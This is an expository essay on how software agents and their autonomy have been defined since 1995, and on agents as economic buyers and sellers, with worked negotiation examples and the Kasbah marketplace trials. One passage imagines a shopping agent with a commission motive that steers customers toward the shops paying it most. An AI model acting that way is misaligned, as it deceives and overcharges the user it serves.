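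In the textbook slides, Wooldridge divided social ability into cooperation, coordination and negotiation. Cooperation is working as a team towards a shared goal. Coordination is managing dependencies between activities, as when two agents need something that only one can use at a time. Negotiation is reaching agreement on matters of common interest, usually through offers and counter-offers. For example, two housemates with one television might agree to watch football tonight and a film tomorrow.

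The older meaning is still in use, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) defines social ability almost exactly as the 1995 survey did. Someone who says a program has social ability may therefore mean that it can bargain, or only that it can send messages in an agreed format.

Neither the survey nor the 1999 chapter explains how to build an agent that bargains. Wooldridge and Jennings left out what they called the macro aspects of agent technology, which concern societies of agents rather than individual ones, because other surveys covered them more thoroughly. Wooldridge likewise restricted his chapter to environments without other agents. This is a large omission for programs that buy and sell, because much of what they face is the behaviour of others.

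### Agents and software objects

Many programmers saw nothing new in this. An object-oriented program consists of objects, each of which stores data and offers methods, or operations, that other objects can call. Objects also communicate by messages, so they look much like agents. ADTmag's *Objects and Agents* (2001) reports that some developers regarded agents as objects with "more bells and whistles".

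Wooldridge distinguishes agents from objects by who decides whether an action takes place. An object can keep its data private, but it cannot control whether a public method runs once another object calls it. If a warehouse object has a public method for selling an item at a given price, any other object can call it, and the sale will go through even at one cent. An agent receives a request, which it may refuse. Wooldridge quotes the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." Wooldridge and Ciancarini, in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, give a version in which agents do it "because they want to".

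The programmer of the warehouse object could make it refuse as an agent does, by adding a line to the method that rejects any offer below the reservation price. Wooldridge anticipated this objection and replied that nothing prevents people from building agents out of objects, but that refusal is not part of the basic object model. This is fair, although it makes the difference one of design convention rather than of what the software can do. The object model suits a program built by one team, whose objects share a purpose and have little reason to refuse each other, but a common purpose cannot be assumed when different firms own the parts.

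Wooldridge named two further differences between agents and objects. The object model does not include flexible behaviour, and each agent has its own thread of control, so it keeps running without waiting to be called. Some languages offer "active objects" with their own threads, which he regarded as essentially agents that may lack flexibility.

An agent's power to refuse can have limits, as a scenario from Shoham shows. Calvin, a welding robot in a car factory, has promised to weld ten cars for Alfred, who handles regular orders. Brenda, who handles special orders, asks Calvin to commit to welding four of her cars as well. Calvin declines because this would conflict with its promise, and Alfred will not release it from that promise. Brenda then turns to the plant's coordinating program, which orders Calvin to weld two of her cars first. Calvin can refuse a request from Brenda but not an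 order from the coordinator, so its control over its own actions depends on who is asking.

### Four programs under both versions

The table shows how the 1995 list and the 1999 definition apply to the thermostat, the mail notifier xbiff, the medical program MYCIN and a compiler, which translates a program into a form that a computer can run.

| Program | Autonomy | Reactivity | Pro-activeness | Social ability | Agent in 1995? | Agent in 1999? |
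|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, but not an intelligent one |
| xbiff | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, but not an intelligent one |
| MYCIN | No | Only to its user | Doubtful: it asks questions to reach a conclusion | Only with its user | No | No |
| Compiler | No | No | Only in the sense that any procedure has a goal | No | No | No |

The two versions differ only in how they classify the thermostat and xbiff. Neither is an agent on the 1995 list, because neither takes the initiative or communicates in an agent language. Both are agents under the 1999 definition, which requires only autonomous action towards a design objective. In 1998, Jennings and colleagues accepted that both were situated and autonomous, but did not count them as agents, because they lacked flexibility.

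Compilers are harder to exclude from the class of agents than it looks, because a compiler reads and writes files, which one could call sensing and acting. Its input determines its output, but this does not distinguish it from a thermostat, whose reading determines its action just as completely. The thermostat differs because it operates "continuously", as Hayes-Roth put it. Jennings and Wooldridge likewise separate functional systems such as compilers from systems that maintain an ongoing interaction with an environment. The 1999 definition does not state this requirement, although Wooldridge remarks elsewhere in the chapter that the interaction is usually ongoing.

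Whether MYCIN counts as an agent depends on what one takes its environment to be. Wooldridge excludes it as disembodied, since it dealt only with its user and never directly with a patient. Yet under the 1995 survey, a user at a screen can be an agent's environment, and MYCIN did ask its user questions and respond to the answers. The exclusion makes sense if the relevant environment is whatever the program's objective concerns, which for MYCIN was the patient's infection. By this standard, a program that recommends shares but leaves the trading to its owner is also excluded. If the owner connects it to live prices and lets it place orders by itself, it becomes an agent under the 1999 definition, even if its reasoning stays the same.

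## Objections to the definition and disputes over autonomy, from 1996

### The payroll program

Franklin and Graesser tested existing definitions of an agent on a payroll program, which takes in hours and pay rates and puts out payments. Hardly anyone would call it an agent, but several definitions had trouble excluding it. IBM's white paper required "some degree of independence", which a payroll program might have if it started itself on a certain day of the month. Franklin and Graesser also asked how Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 list would classify a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language. Wooldridge and Jennings let a user at a screen count as an agent's environment and did not specify how rich the language had to be, so such a program would meet more of their list than one might expect. They could reply that it still lacks pro-activeness,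 since a program that pays people merely because the clock has reached the 28th takes no initiative.

Under Franklin and Graesser's own definition, an agent must keep sensing and acting over time, follow its own agenda, and affect through its actions what it senses later. A payroll program usually fails this definition because it runs once and then waits for somebody to call it again, and because its payments do not normally change what it reads next. A spell checker that runs only on request fails for the same reasons, but one that corrected mistakes as a writer typed might well be an agent. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its surroundings, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a place without light.

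With small changes, the payroll program could count as an agent. If it calculates each month's tax from the total it has paid since January, it reads figures that its own earlier payments produced. If a timer also starts it every month, one could argue that it acts over time as well. Franklin and Graesser expected such problems and wrote their definition "knowing full well that it must fail around the edges".

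They also accepted that thermostats and bacteria are agents. They answered the objection that their definition admitted too much by starting with a very broad class, which they agreed was probably too large to be useful, and letting researchers define smaller classes by adding properties such as learning or mobility. Jennings and Wooldridge later distinguished intelligent agents from agents in much the same way.

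However, Franklin and Graesser also held that every agent is goal-oriented, by which they meant that it does not simply act in response to the environment. A thermostat does only that. It can have an agenda only in the sense that its designers had one, but Franklin and Graesser accepted this sense, since they counted goals that someone else had designed into a program as the program's own.

Their condition about future sensing is still useful for programs in markets. A program meets the condition if its orders move the price it reads a moment later. A program that just prints a price forecast meets it only if enough traders act on the forecast to move the price.

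### Whether agency depends on the observer

In his introduction to a 1997 book on software agents, Jeffrey Bradshaw contrasted two ways of defining an agent. One is to list its attributes, as Wooldridge and Jennings did. The other is to treat agency as something people ascribe to a program when they find it useful to do so, in which case no list of attributes could settle whether a program is an agent. Russell and Norvig held a similar view when they called the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems.

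In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) count anything that serves somebody's purpose as an agent. In their example, a half-full cup on a café table is an agent while it stores a customer's tea. A waiter who sees the cup this way leaves it alone, while one who thinks nobody wants the tea sees a mere object and clears it away.

Calling a program an agent can be useful without being the only reasonable way to describe it, so two observers may disagree and have no way to settle the matter. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to settle such questions by experiment. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had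 become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their smallest example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up where it meant to go with probability p and slips the other way with probability 1 − p. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

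pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this comes to 0.70, so the mouse should go right. If the experimenters change q to 0.1, the chance falls to 0.30, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left once it has learned about the change over repeated trials. It should also switch if q stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that p drops below 0.5.

The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. The mouse will still respond to where the cheese is likely to be even if getting it has no further effect, which marks the cheese as the objective. Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure identifies all decisions and objectives correctly under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best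 available policy, which few real buyers do. The procedure can also mistake two agents with the same objective, such as a person and a robot assistant, for a single agent.

One could test a thermostat by altering the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room was cold, so it is not an agent by this test, although Franklin and Graesser count it as one. It responds to changes in temperature but not to a change in what its own switch does. Its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the altered heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward, in the same way. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished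 policy no longer changes.

The outcome also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they left out the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its objective. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and call the choice of variables a frame.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) quote this acknowledgement to support a broader claim. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. They argue that an observer can judge whether a system meets any of these conditions only after making a choice that the system itself does not determine. The four choices together form a reference frame.

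An observer could draw the thermostat's boundary around the sensor and switch alone, or include the heater. Whether the thermostat or the person who set the dial is the source of the heating depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° fits the description "its goal is to set the temperature to 20°", so the observer needs some principle for ruling out trivial goals. A working thermostat changes its output when the room cools, which might count as adapting, but one could equally say that it never adapts because it always applies the same fixed rule.

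Abel and colleagues describe this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Once people agree on a frame, the experiment with the altered heater gives the same result whoever performs it, and people can have good reasons for choosing one frame over another. Someone who wants to know whether a thermostat will cope with a new heater needs to ask whether its rule would change, while someone who only wants a warm room tonight does not. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. The 1995 list can still serve as a set of things to look for once an observer has decided where the program ends and what would count as initiative.

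### Control over beliefs and goals

Disagreement about autonomy has lasted longer, partly because the 1995 definition combines freedom from intervention with control over one's own actions and internal state. A program could easily run without intervention while having little of that control.

Castelfranchi distinguished executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a task, from motivational autonomy, which requires the agent to have goals of its own, although these may start with somebody else. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, separates goals that others write into an agent, which leave it no real choice, from goals that it adopts. An ordered goal counts as adopted if the agent could disobey and has some motive to obey. Trade depends on agents adopting each other's goals. Castelfranchi quotes Adam Smith's observation that we owe our dinner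 to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, who each adopt the customer's goal as a means to their own.

Castelfranchi wanted an agent to control its beliefs as well. Huber describes Castelfranchi's design as a double filter in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*. The agent reasons about outside information before accepting it, and outside influences can change its goals only through its beliefs. Castelfranchi adds that promises and threats cannot change another agent's beliefs. He calls this the Pascal law, presumably after Blaise Pascal, who argued that the prospect of heaven makes it worth betting on God.

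For example, a seller who offers $50 off gives a buyer a reason to buy a laptop today, but no reason to believe that it is new. The buyer needs evidence for that, such as a dated receipt. The offer may well lead the buyer to believe that the price will be $50 lower, but only if the buyer finds the seller credible. For software, the Pascal law is a rule for designers. A programmer could easily write a buying program that marks a laptop as new whenever the seller pays it to, but that program would not control its own beliefs in Castelfranchi's sense.

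Huber turned these ideas into a measurement. He counted the layers of reasoning and representation on the shortest path from outside influences to an agent's beliefs, and did the same for its goals, intentions and capabilities. At a score of zero, outsiders have complete control. At infinity, nobody can influence the agent, and Huber thought it would probably be "completely sociopathic". Separate scores are useful because a program might protect its goals well but still believe everything it reads. However, the number of layers indicates little about their quality, and one careful check of a seller's claims may protect a buyer better than several careless ones.

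### Autonomy as the opposite of dependence

Neither filter helps an agent that cannot get what it needs. Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993), in *Foundations for interaction*, had already argued that any theory of interaction among autonomous agents must explain how they depend on each other. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, based their account of autonomy on this dependence. They held that, for a given goal and a resource that goal requires, an agent is either autonomous from others or dependent on them.

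*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) gives the later form of the theory. One agent depends on another for a goal if it cannot achieve the goal itself and the other can, whether or not either knows it. Dependence is reciprocal when each needs the other for a different goal, which is the basis of exchange. For example, a buyer needs a spare part and the seller needs money, and neither has to care whether the other succeeds.

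On this account, a program's autonomy can change while its code stays the same. If only one firm stocks the part, the program depends on that firm. When nineteen others start to stock it, the program still needs a seller, but not any particular one. If it must get the part from one firm and delivery from another, it depends on both. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that joining a group can reduce autonomy in some ways and increase it in others. A buyer in a purchasing club might give up its choice of supplier and gain a discount it could not have obtained alone.

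Bargaining power rests on what the parties believe about their dependence on each other, and those beliefs may be wrong. A program that has found only one of the twenty sellers will probably bargain as if it had no alternative. Learning about the others would give it more power without any new money or skill.

### Goals from an agent's own motivations

Luck and d'Inverno defined autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. In their scheme, an object has only features and possible actions. It becomes an agent when it has a goal or someone gives it one, as with the teacup or a rock that a camper uses to hammer in tent pegs. They complained that Wooldridge and Jennings had quoted the dictionary definition of "agent" but left out its second sense, one who acts for another. They argued that if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate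 their own goals. They called these agents autonomous.

In Luck and d'Inverno's account, autonomous agents generate goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that do not themselves describe a state of the world. Greed, for instance, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno also imagine a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally sets itself the goal of fitting tyres to cars, but it may switch to recharging its batteries when its power runs low, and it can decide to pause if it is close to overheating.

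Huber objected that such an agent would still count as autonomous even if an outside force completely dominated its motivations. The tyre-fitting robot has this problem, because its designers presumably decided that achievement would mean fitting tyres. Luck and d'Inverno also did not specify how motivations turn into goals, so in an actual program it is hard to distinguish a motivation from a very general goal. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) set a higher standard, arguing that current AI systems lack genuine autonomy because they work within pre-programmed objectives and lack the capacity for critical self-reflection.

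Luck and d'Inverno held that autonomy has no degrees, because an agent either generates its own goals or does not. They softened this position in a later paper. *Autonomy* keeps the absolute notion for theory but accepts independence, which does come in degrees, as a practical approximation. They still distinguish the two, because an autonomous agent can depend on another for a particular goal without losing its autonomy. They also claim support from Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda", but this is doubtful, since Franklin and Graesser included software whose goals come from somebody else.

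### One shopping program on each reading

Suppose a customer tells a program to buy a laptop for at most $800. The program searches several shops, makes offers and pays without asking the customer anything further, but it cannot refuse the job.

| Meaning of autonomy | Is the program autonomous? |
|---|---|
| Independence from intervention, as in the 1995 definition | Yes, while it carries out the purchase |
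| Executive autonomy (Castelfranchi) | Yes, because it chooses the shops and the offers |
| Control over its own beliefs (Castelfranchi) | Only if it checks sellers' claims before accepting them |
| Motivational autonomy (Castelfranchi) | No, because the customer sets the goal and the program has no choice about it |
| Freedom from dependence (Castelfranchi and Falcone) | From any one seller, if others have a suitable laptop, but not from the customer, whose money it needs |
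| Goals generated from its own motivations (Luck and d'Inverno) | No, it is an agent but not an autonomous one |

These answers conflict only if the word "autonomous" has to cover them all. Castelfranchi suggests saying whom an agent is autonomous from, in what context and for which goal. The customer can then call the program autonomous from its owner in choosing among shops, but not in deciding what to buy. Some cases are still unclear. If every laptop costs more than $800 and the program decides to look for a tablet, it has changed its goal to suit the circumstances. Luck and d'Inverno treat the ability to do this as a sign of autonomy in software that works for a user, but the customer may have wanted only a laptop.

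More autonomy is not always better for the customer. If the firm that runs the program gave it a standing desire to earn commission, the program could generate its own goals, such as steering customers towards the shops that pay the most. It would then be autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's definition, and the customer would probably pay more for the laptop. Control over beliefs is more clearly in the customer's interest, because a program that checks what sellers tell it is harder to cheat.

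## Software agents as economic decision-makers, from the 1990s

A customer who sends a program to buy a laptop has to specify which outcomes are better. Economists represent such preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. They then assume that a decision-maker chooses the option with the highest utility on average. In the 1990s computer scientists began to build software on this model, and economists have since borrowed ideas from computer science. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on the economics of AI agents, defines these agents as autonomous systems that "perceive, reason, and act" for human principals, which is very close to Hayes-Roth's definition.

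### The economist's agent in terms of percepts and actions

For a program that buys things, the percepts are prices and offers, and the actions are bids, purchases and refusals. Reasoning means choosing the action with the highest expected utility, given what the program has perceived. Let p be the sequence of percepts so far, Pr(s | p) the probability that the environment is in state s given those percepts, and u(a, s) the utility of taking action a in that state. Then

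*action*(p) = the action a in A that maximises Σ Pr(s | p) × u(a, s), summed over all states s.

Suppose the program can detect that a spare part costs $10 but not whether the part is sound. A sound part is worth $15 to the program's owner and a defective one is worth nothing. The program can use the average value of parts at that price to decide whether to buy both kinds or neither. If 80% are sound, the average is $12 and the program should buy. If only 60% are sound, the average is $9 and it should refuse.

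Economics adds preferences and equilibrium to the agent model. Wooldridge's S, P, I and A do not represent the customer, but the utility function u can record what the customer wants and how much. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own action. Designers can try to predict this equilibrium when many agents respond to each other.

The agent account adds timing, limited perception and communication. The formula puts no limit on how long a program may take to evaluate it. Jennings and colleagues use the term "calculative rationality" for choosing the action that would have been best at the moment the agent started to deliberate. A bidder with this property may find the best bid only after the auction has closed. The formula also takes the percepts as given, whereas a shopping program has to decide which sellers to look at and what to say to them.

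Economic theory can represent time by treating the same item at different dates as different goods. Wellman and Wurman (1998), in *Market-aware agents for a multiagent world*, show that the number of goods then grows quickly. A newspaper would need a separate market for every combination of the date printed on it and the date a reader can have it. In one of their systems, which traded network capacity, they used only two periods, the present and the future.

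### Artificial economies and rules for negotiation

In *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993), Wellman proposed solving planning problems by setting up an artificial economy and computing its equilibrium. His system, WALRAS, is named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. The programmer defines a set of goods and two kinds of agent, producers and consumers. Producers turn some goods into others for profit. Each consumer starts with a stock of goods and chooses its preferred bundle from those that cost no more than its stock is worth. The economy is in competitive equilibrium when every agent's plan is its best one at the going prices and supply equals demand for every good, so that no agent can gain unless another loses.

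Walras had imagined an auctioneer who finds these prices by trial and error:

new price = old price + α × (demand − supply)

Suppose 10 hours of computer time are for sale, and the agents' total demand is 30 − 2 × price hours. At a price of 4, they demand 22 hours, 12 more than are for sale. With α = 0.25, the price rises to 7, then 8.5, then 9.25, and approaches 10, where demand equals supply. With α = 1, the price alternates between 4 and 16 forever.

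In WALRAS, each agent instead sends the auction its whole demand curve, so the auction can find the price of 10 without this back and forth. But a new price for one good changes agents' demand for the others, so they revise their bids until prices stop changing. Wellman notes that the process will settle if a rise in one price never lowers the demand for another good. Printers and ink break this condition, because when printers cost more, people buy fewer of them and so less ink.

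Agents in WALRAS deal only with the auctions and need no direct information about each other. Prices summarise what everyone else wants, as long as no single agent is large enough to move those prices. WALRAS suits an economy with one designer, because a designer such as Wellman could program even a large agent to ignore its own effect on prices. A firm that wrote its own agent would have no reason to do this, and if it were the only seller of computer time, it would probably hold some back to keep the price up.

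Rosenschein and Genesereth had already dropped the assumption that agents are benevolent. Rosenschein then studied programs from different designers with Gilad Zlotkin. Together they wrote *Rules of Encounter* (1994), which Hebrew University lists as the most frequently cited of its early work on groups of agents. IBM cannot dictate the private strategy of Apple's program, but the two firms can agree on public rules. Rosenschein and Zlotkin studied how such rules change which strategies are worth programming.

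One of Rosenschein and Zlotkin's examples is a telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers each time somebody dials. Three carriers could carry a call at a cost of 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid, the cheapest carrier has an incentive to guess how high it can bid and still win. It might try 21 cents and lose the call to a carrier with higher costs. Rosenschein and Zlotkin propose a Vickrey auction instead, in which the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid, here 20 cents. A carrier's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it is paid. Bidding above its cost could lose it a profitable call, and bidding below could win it a call at a loss, so it does best to bid its true cost. The drawback is that the customer pays 20 cents instead of 18, though the real difference is somewhat smaller because carriers would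 not have bid so honestly under the first rule.

Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, thought that game theory might suit software better than it suits people. Critics had rightly objected that it treats people as far more rational than they are, but a program can calculate much more than a person can. Jennings and colleagues were more doubtful. They pointed out that Rosenschein's models assumed both sides knew each other's payoffs and cared about a single quantity, whereas real negotiators keep their preferences private and bargain over several issues at once. They contrasted these models with PERSUADER, in which programs representing a union, a company and a mediator exchange proposals about wages, pensions and seniority. The Vickrey auction partly answers their objection, since a bidder needs to know only its own costs.

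### The 1998 exchange on rationality

A workshop panel in 1997 discussed how far the economist's agent should serve as a model for software. Its members were the economist Ken Binmore, Castelfranchi, Wooldridge, and James Doran, who built artificial societies of simple programs. Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues (1998) wrote up the discussion in *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems*.

Castelfranchi argued that the theory of rational choice should be an "empty shell" that describes how an agent should choose given its motives, whatever they are, including altruism. He accused economists of agreeing with this in principle but still assuming that agents are selfish and seek profit. He also objected to treating utility as a goal itself. An agent that only maximises utility considers every use of its resources and takes the most rewarding one, while an agent with a goal starts from the goal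 and looks for means. Given $800 for a laptop, a program that only maximises utility might choose a bicycle as better value. The customer probably wants a program that has buying a laptop as its goal. A designer can get the same result from a utility maximiser by giving any outcome without a laptop a very low utility, but has to remember to do so.

Binmore answered the complaint that real agents have limited time and memory by pointing to economic models that already allow for these limits. The models represent agents as machines with a finite number of internal states and penalize them for complexity. This accounts for the effort of deliberation but gives a programmer no rule for when an agent should stop thinking and bid.

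The panel also discussed whether agents should act in the interests of their society. Castelfranchi saw two ways to bring this about: rewards and penalties that make it in an agent's own interest, or agents with a built-in concern for others. Binmore replied that a workable society "cannot rely on people being saints" and that only arrangements in which everyone responds to their own incentives will last. Software complicates his argument because a designer can build an agent that puts others first. Wellman did something like this when he made large agents ignore their power over prices. But Binmore's point holds in a market open to everyone's programs, where some owners may build agents to exploit the selfless ones.

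### The Kasbah marketplace

Kasbah, a website that Chavez and Maes built at the MIT Media Lab in 1996, gave ordinary users software agents that negotiated sales for them. In their paper *Kasbah*, they called the selling agents pro-active because the agents sought out buyers, whereas buyers have to find a classified ad themselves. They also called the agents autonomous because, once released, they negotiated without their users. A seller set a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The agent then lowered its asking price from the first to the second along a straight line or one of two curves.

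Chavez and Maes printed the log of one sale. Agent 1 was selling an ace of spades at a price set to fall from 100 to 50 in just under four minutes. Agent 3 was looking for any spade, and its offers would start at 70 and could rise to 110. After 77 seconds, Agent 3 offered 81, and Agent 1 refused because its price was then 83. Nineteen seconds later, Agent 1's price had fallen to 79, so it offered the card to Agent 3, which accepted. Agent 1 had recorded the earlier offer of 81, but it used such records only to decide which agent to contact next, not to set its price.

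People who tried the system were disappointed when agents did "dumb" things, such as accepting an offer when a better one was available. They also disliked having to choose a price curve. Chavez and Maes observed that people selling a house tell their estate agent that it is taking a long time to sell and leave the rest to the agent, rather than asking for a switch from a cubic price decay to a linear one.

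In October 1996, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues ran a larger trial, described in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*. They gave 171 people at a symposium three objects each and 50 "bits" of play money, and sold wine at the end of the day for 70 bits a bottle. They had changed the agents so that a selling agent first asked the most promising buying agent what it would pay, and charged that amount if it was more than the seller's own price. They otherwise kept the agents simple, because early tests suggested that people were uneasy about handing a sale to a program they could not predict. Users apparently wanted agents that were both cleverer and easier to understand.

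In six hours the participants created 625 agents, and 510 of them made deals, which comes to about 255 sales, since each sale involves two agents. The figure is somewhat inflated, because the organisers added agents of their own near the end to distribute leftover goods. "Anxious" buyers, whose bids rose quickly, paid about 45 bits for a mug, while "frugal" ones paid about 25, but 90% of the anxious mug buyers got one, compared with 65% of the frugal ones. For most other goods the frugal agents made deals more often, which nobody had expected. Chavez and colleagues suggest that this happened because users had adjusted their agents' prices during the day.

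At one point somebody spread a false rumour that everyone would get a free watch, and the price of watches collapsed. The Kasbah agents could not perceive the rumour. Their prices depended only on the time of day and on what their users had entered, and the users themselves rushed to change the prices. A Kasbah agent therefore had autonomy and some pro-activeness but very little reactivity, so its user had to respond to events in the market.

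Some participants also bought more than they could pay for, partly because each agent negotiated without knowing what the user's other agents were spending. Chavez and colleagues concluded that users' trust would limit how sophisticated such agents could be more than the state of AI would. One day of trading with play money is weak evidence for such a general claim. The researchers planned a longer trial across MIT, with a way to report people who backed out of deals. Smith (1998), in *Kasbah@MIT*, describes the system that followed.

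### One negotiation worked through

A negotiation is easy to follow by hand if the programs change their prices in fixed steps instead of along Kasbah's curves. Suppose a buyer's reservation price is 50 and a seller's is 30. Any price in between benefits both, and they have 20 units of gain to divide. The buyer's program opens at 20 and raises its bid by 5 each round. The seller's opens at 60 and lowers its price by 4 each round.

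| Concessions made by each | Buyer's bid | Seller's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 25 | 56 |
| 2 | 30 | 52 |
| 3 | 35 | 48 |
| 4 | 40 | 44 |
| 5 | 45 | 40 |

The offers cross after five concessions, and the programs settle at the midpoint, 42.5. The buyer gains 7.5 and the seller 12.5. Both opened 30 away from their limits, so the seller does better only because it concedes more slowly. If the buyer's steps were also 4, the two would meet at 40 and each gain 10. With steps of 3, the buyer would make a sixth concession but pay only 37.

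Conceding slowly helps a negotiating program as long as there is enough time. Shahidi and colleagues note that classic bargaining models assume people are impatient, whereas a program is limited by computing power and can keep many negotiations going for months. But if both programs conceded only 1 at a time, they would need 20 concessions to meet, and with a deadline after ten rounds they would miss a deal that both owners wanted.

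Suppose that after three concessions, when the bids stand at 35 and 48, another seller offers the same item at a fixed price of 38. A buyer that only follows its schedule will still pay 42.5. One that responds can take the new offer and gain 12, or treat 38 as its new limit and keep haggling. If it keeps haggling, the first seller would come down to 44, 40 and then 36, and they would settle at 37. That saves 1 more but takes three rounds, during which the offer of 38 might disappear. The outside offer tests reactivity, because a response is worth something only while the offer lasts. If the program has to look for other sellers itself, the same case tests pro-activeness.

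Without the outside offer, a seller that learns the buyer's limit can stop conceding and make a final offer of 49. A buyer that accepts anything below its limit will agree, which leaves it with a gain of 1 and the seller with 19. Varian saw this as a particular danger for purchasing programs, because they need their owners' limits in order to work. The leak tests the buyer's autonomy, which under the 1995 definition includes control over its own internal state.

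To control its internal state, a program also has to control the actions that reveal it, because others can infer a hidden price limit from the offers it accepts. Varian describes a selling program that accepts any offer above its reservation price. A buyer can start at zero and raise its bid a little at a time until the program accepts, paying barely more than that price. In the same way, a seller could start at 60 and come down in steps of 1 to sell at about 50 to a buyer whose limit is about 50.

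However, the leak would do little harm if the rival offer of 38 were still open, since a seller who insisted on 49 would lose the sale. Varian's own remedy was to choose rules under which an agent loses nothing by revealing its limit, such as those of a Vickrey auction. But a Vickrey auction sets the price from a second bidder's bid, and there is no second bidder when one buyer bargains with one seller.

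Neither program in this negotiation has much social ability in the stricter sense, because each would make the same sequence of bids whoever was on the other side. Jennings and colleagues report experiments with a model called Bazaar, in which agents could learn about each other as they negotiated. The agents' combined gains were close to the maximum when all of them learned and much lower when none did. When only one learned, it did better, but the others and the group as a whole lost.

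### When a delegate's choices differ from its principal's preferences

The buyer's program had to follow only one number. Most purchases are harder to describe. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect the choices of AI agents to match their principals' preferences only imperfectly. People cannot rank everything they might buy, just as they cannot write a contract that covers every eventuality. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, a house seller mostly cares about price and speed, but the buyer may also care about schools, commuting time, layout, neighbourhood safety and much else. The buyer's agent therefore has many more preferences to account for and could get more of them wrong.

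Hadfield and Koh ask how imperfect delegation affects market efficiency. Their benchmark is the theory behind Wellman's WALRAS, in which competitive equilibrium leaves no gains from trade unrealized. Agents that search and compare prices easily should bring real markets closer to this benchmark, but imperfect delegation works against this in two ways. At given prices, customers end up with goods that are not the best for them. If the agents' mistakes also shift total demand, prices no longer reflect what people want, which affects even people who shop for themselves.

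Prices stay accurate if each consumer has little effect on them and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose 10,000 customers each want ten units of a good, and each customer's program orders either eight or twelve at random. Every order is off by 20%, but the total will typically differ from 100,000 by only about 200, or 0.2%. The price is almost exactly right even though no customer got the right amount. If the programs instead share a bias and all order eleven, demand is 10% too high. With a fixed supply, the price has to rise even though nobody wants more.

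Independence is the more doubtful of these conditions. Hadfield and Koh point out elsewhere in the chapter that many firms may run copies of the same agent, whose mistakes would then be correlated. A third party could also manipulate many agents in the same direction.

A mismatch can sometimes help consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which distorted choices change the demand curve so that sellers charge less, and consumers can be better off overall despite the mistakes. Their other examples are less encouraging, including a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. If enough characteristics matter, a person does better by meeting two candidates than by letting a slightly inaccurate clone search an unlimited number.

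Principals may also create a mismatch on purpose. An old idea in bargaining theory is that a negotiator can gain by sending a delegate who is less eager to agree, and Hadfield and Koh note that software makes such delegates much easier to produce. In the negotiation above, the buyer's owner could give the program a limit of 40 instead of 50, and the seller's owner could give theirs a limit of 45 instead of 30. The opening bids and steps stay the same, except that neither program goes past its limit.

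| | Seller's program has the true limit, 30 | Seller's program has a limit of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's program has the true limit, 50** | Price 42.5; buyer gains 7.5, seller 12.5 | Price 45; buyer gains 5, seller 15 |
| **Buyer's program has a limit of 40** | Price 40; each gains 10 | No deal; neither gains |

Either owner gains by exaggerating if the other doesn't, but if both exaggerate, the whole 20 is lost. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of "race to the bottom". This small example has two equilibria, and in each of them exactly one owner exaggerates. The theory doesn't determine which one will occur. In 1998 Binmore had said something similar about societies, that they learn from their history which equilibrium to play.

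### Simulated consumers and firms

When thousands of agents respond to each other, working out the result by hand is often impractical, so researchers simulate it. Doran favoured this approach on the 1997 panel. He wanted to find out by experiment which concepts explain a society, without assuming that rationality would be one of them.

Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, use Wooldridge and Jennings's four properties from 1995 as requirements for simulated agents. A simulated shopper needs autonomy to make purchases without the researcher intervening, reactivity to respond when a price changes, and pro-activeness to compare shops before it runs out of something. Social ability covers both cooperation and competition, which Gao and colleagues consider critical for simulating markets and consumer decisions. They extend reactivity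 to include learning from experience, which the 1995 definition did not require.

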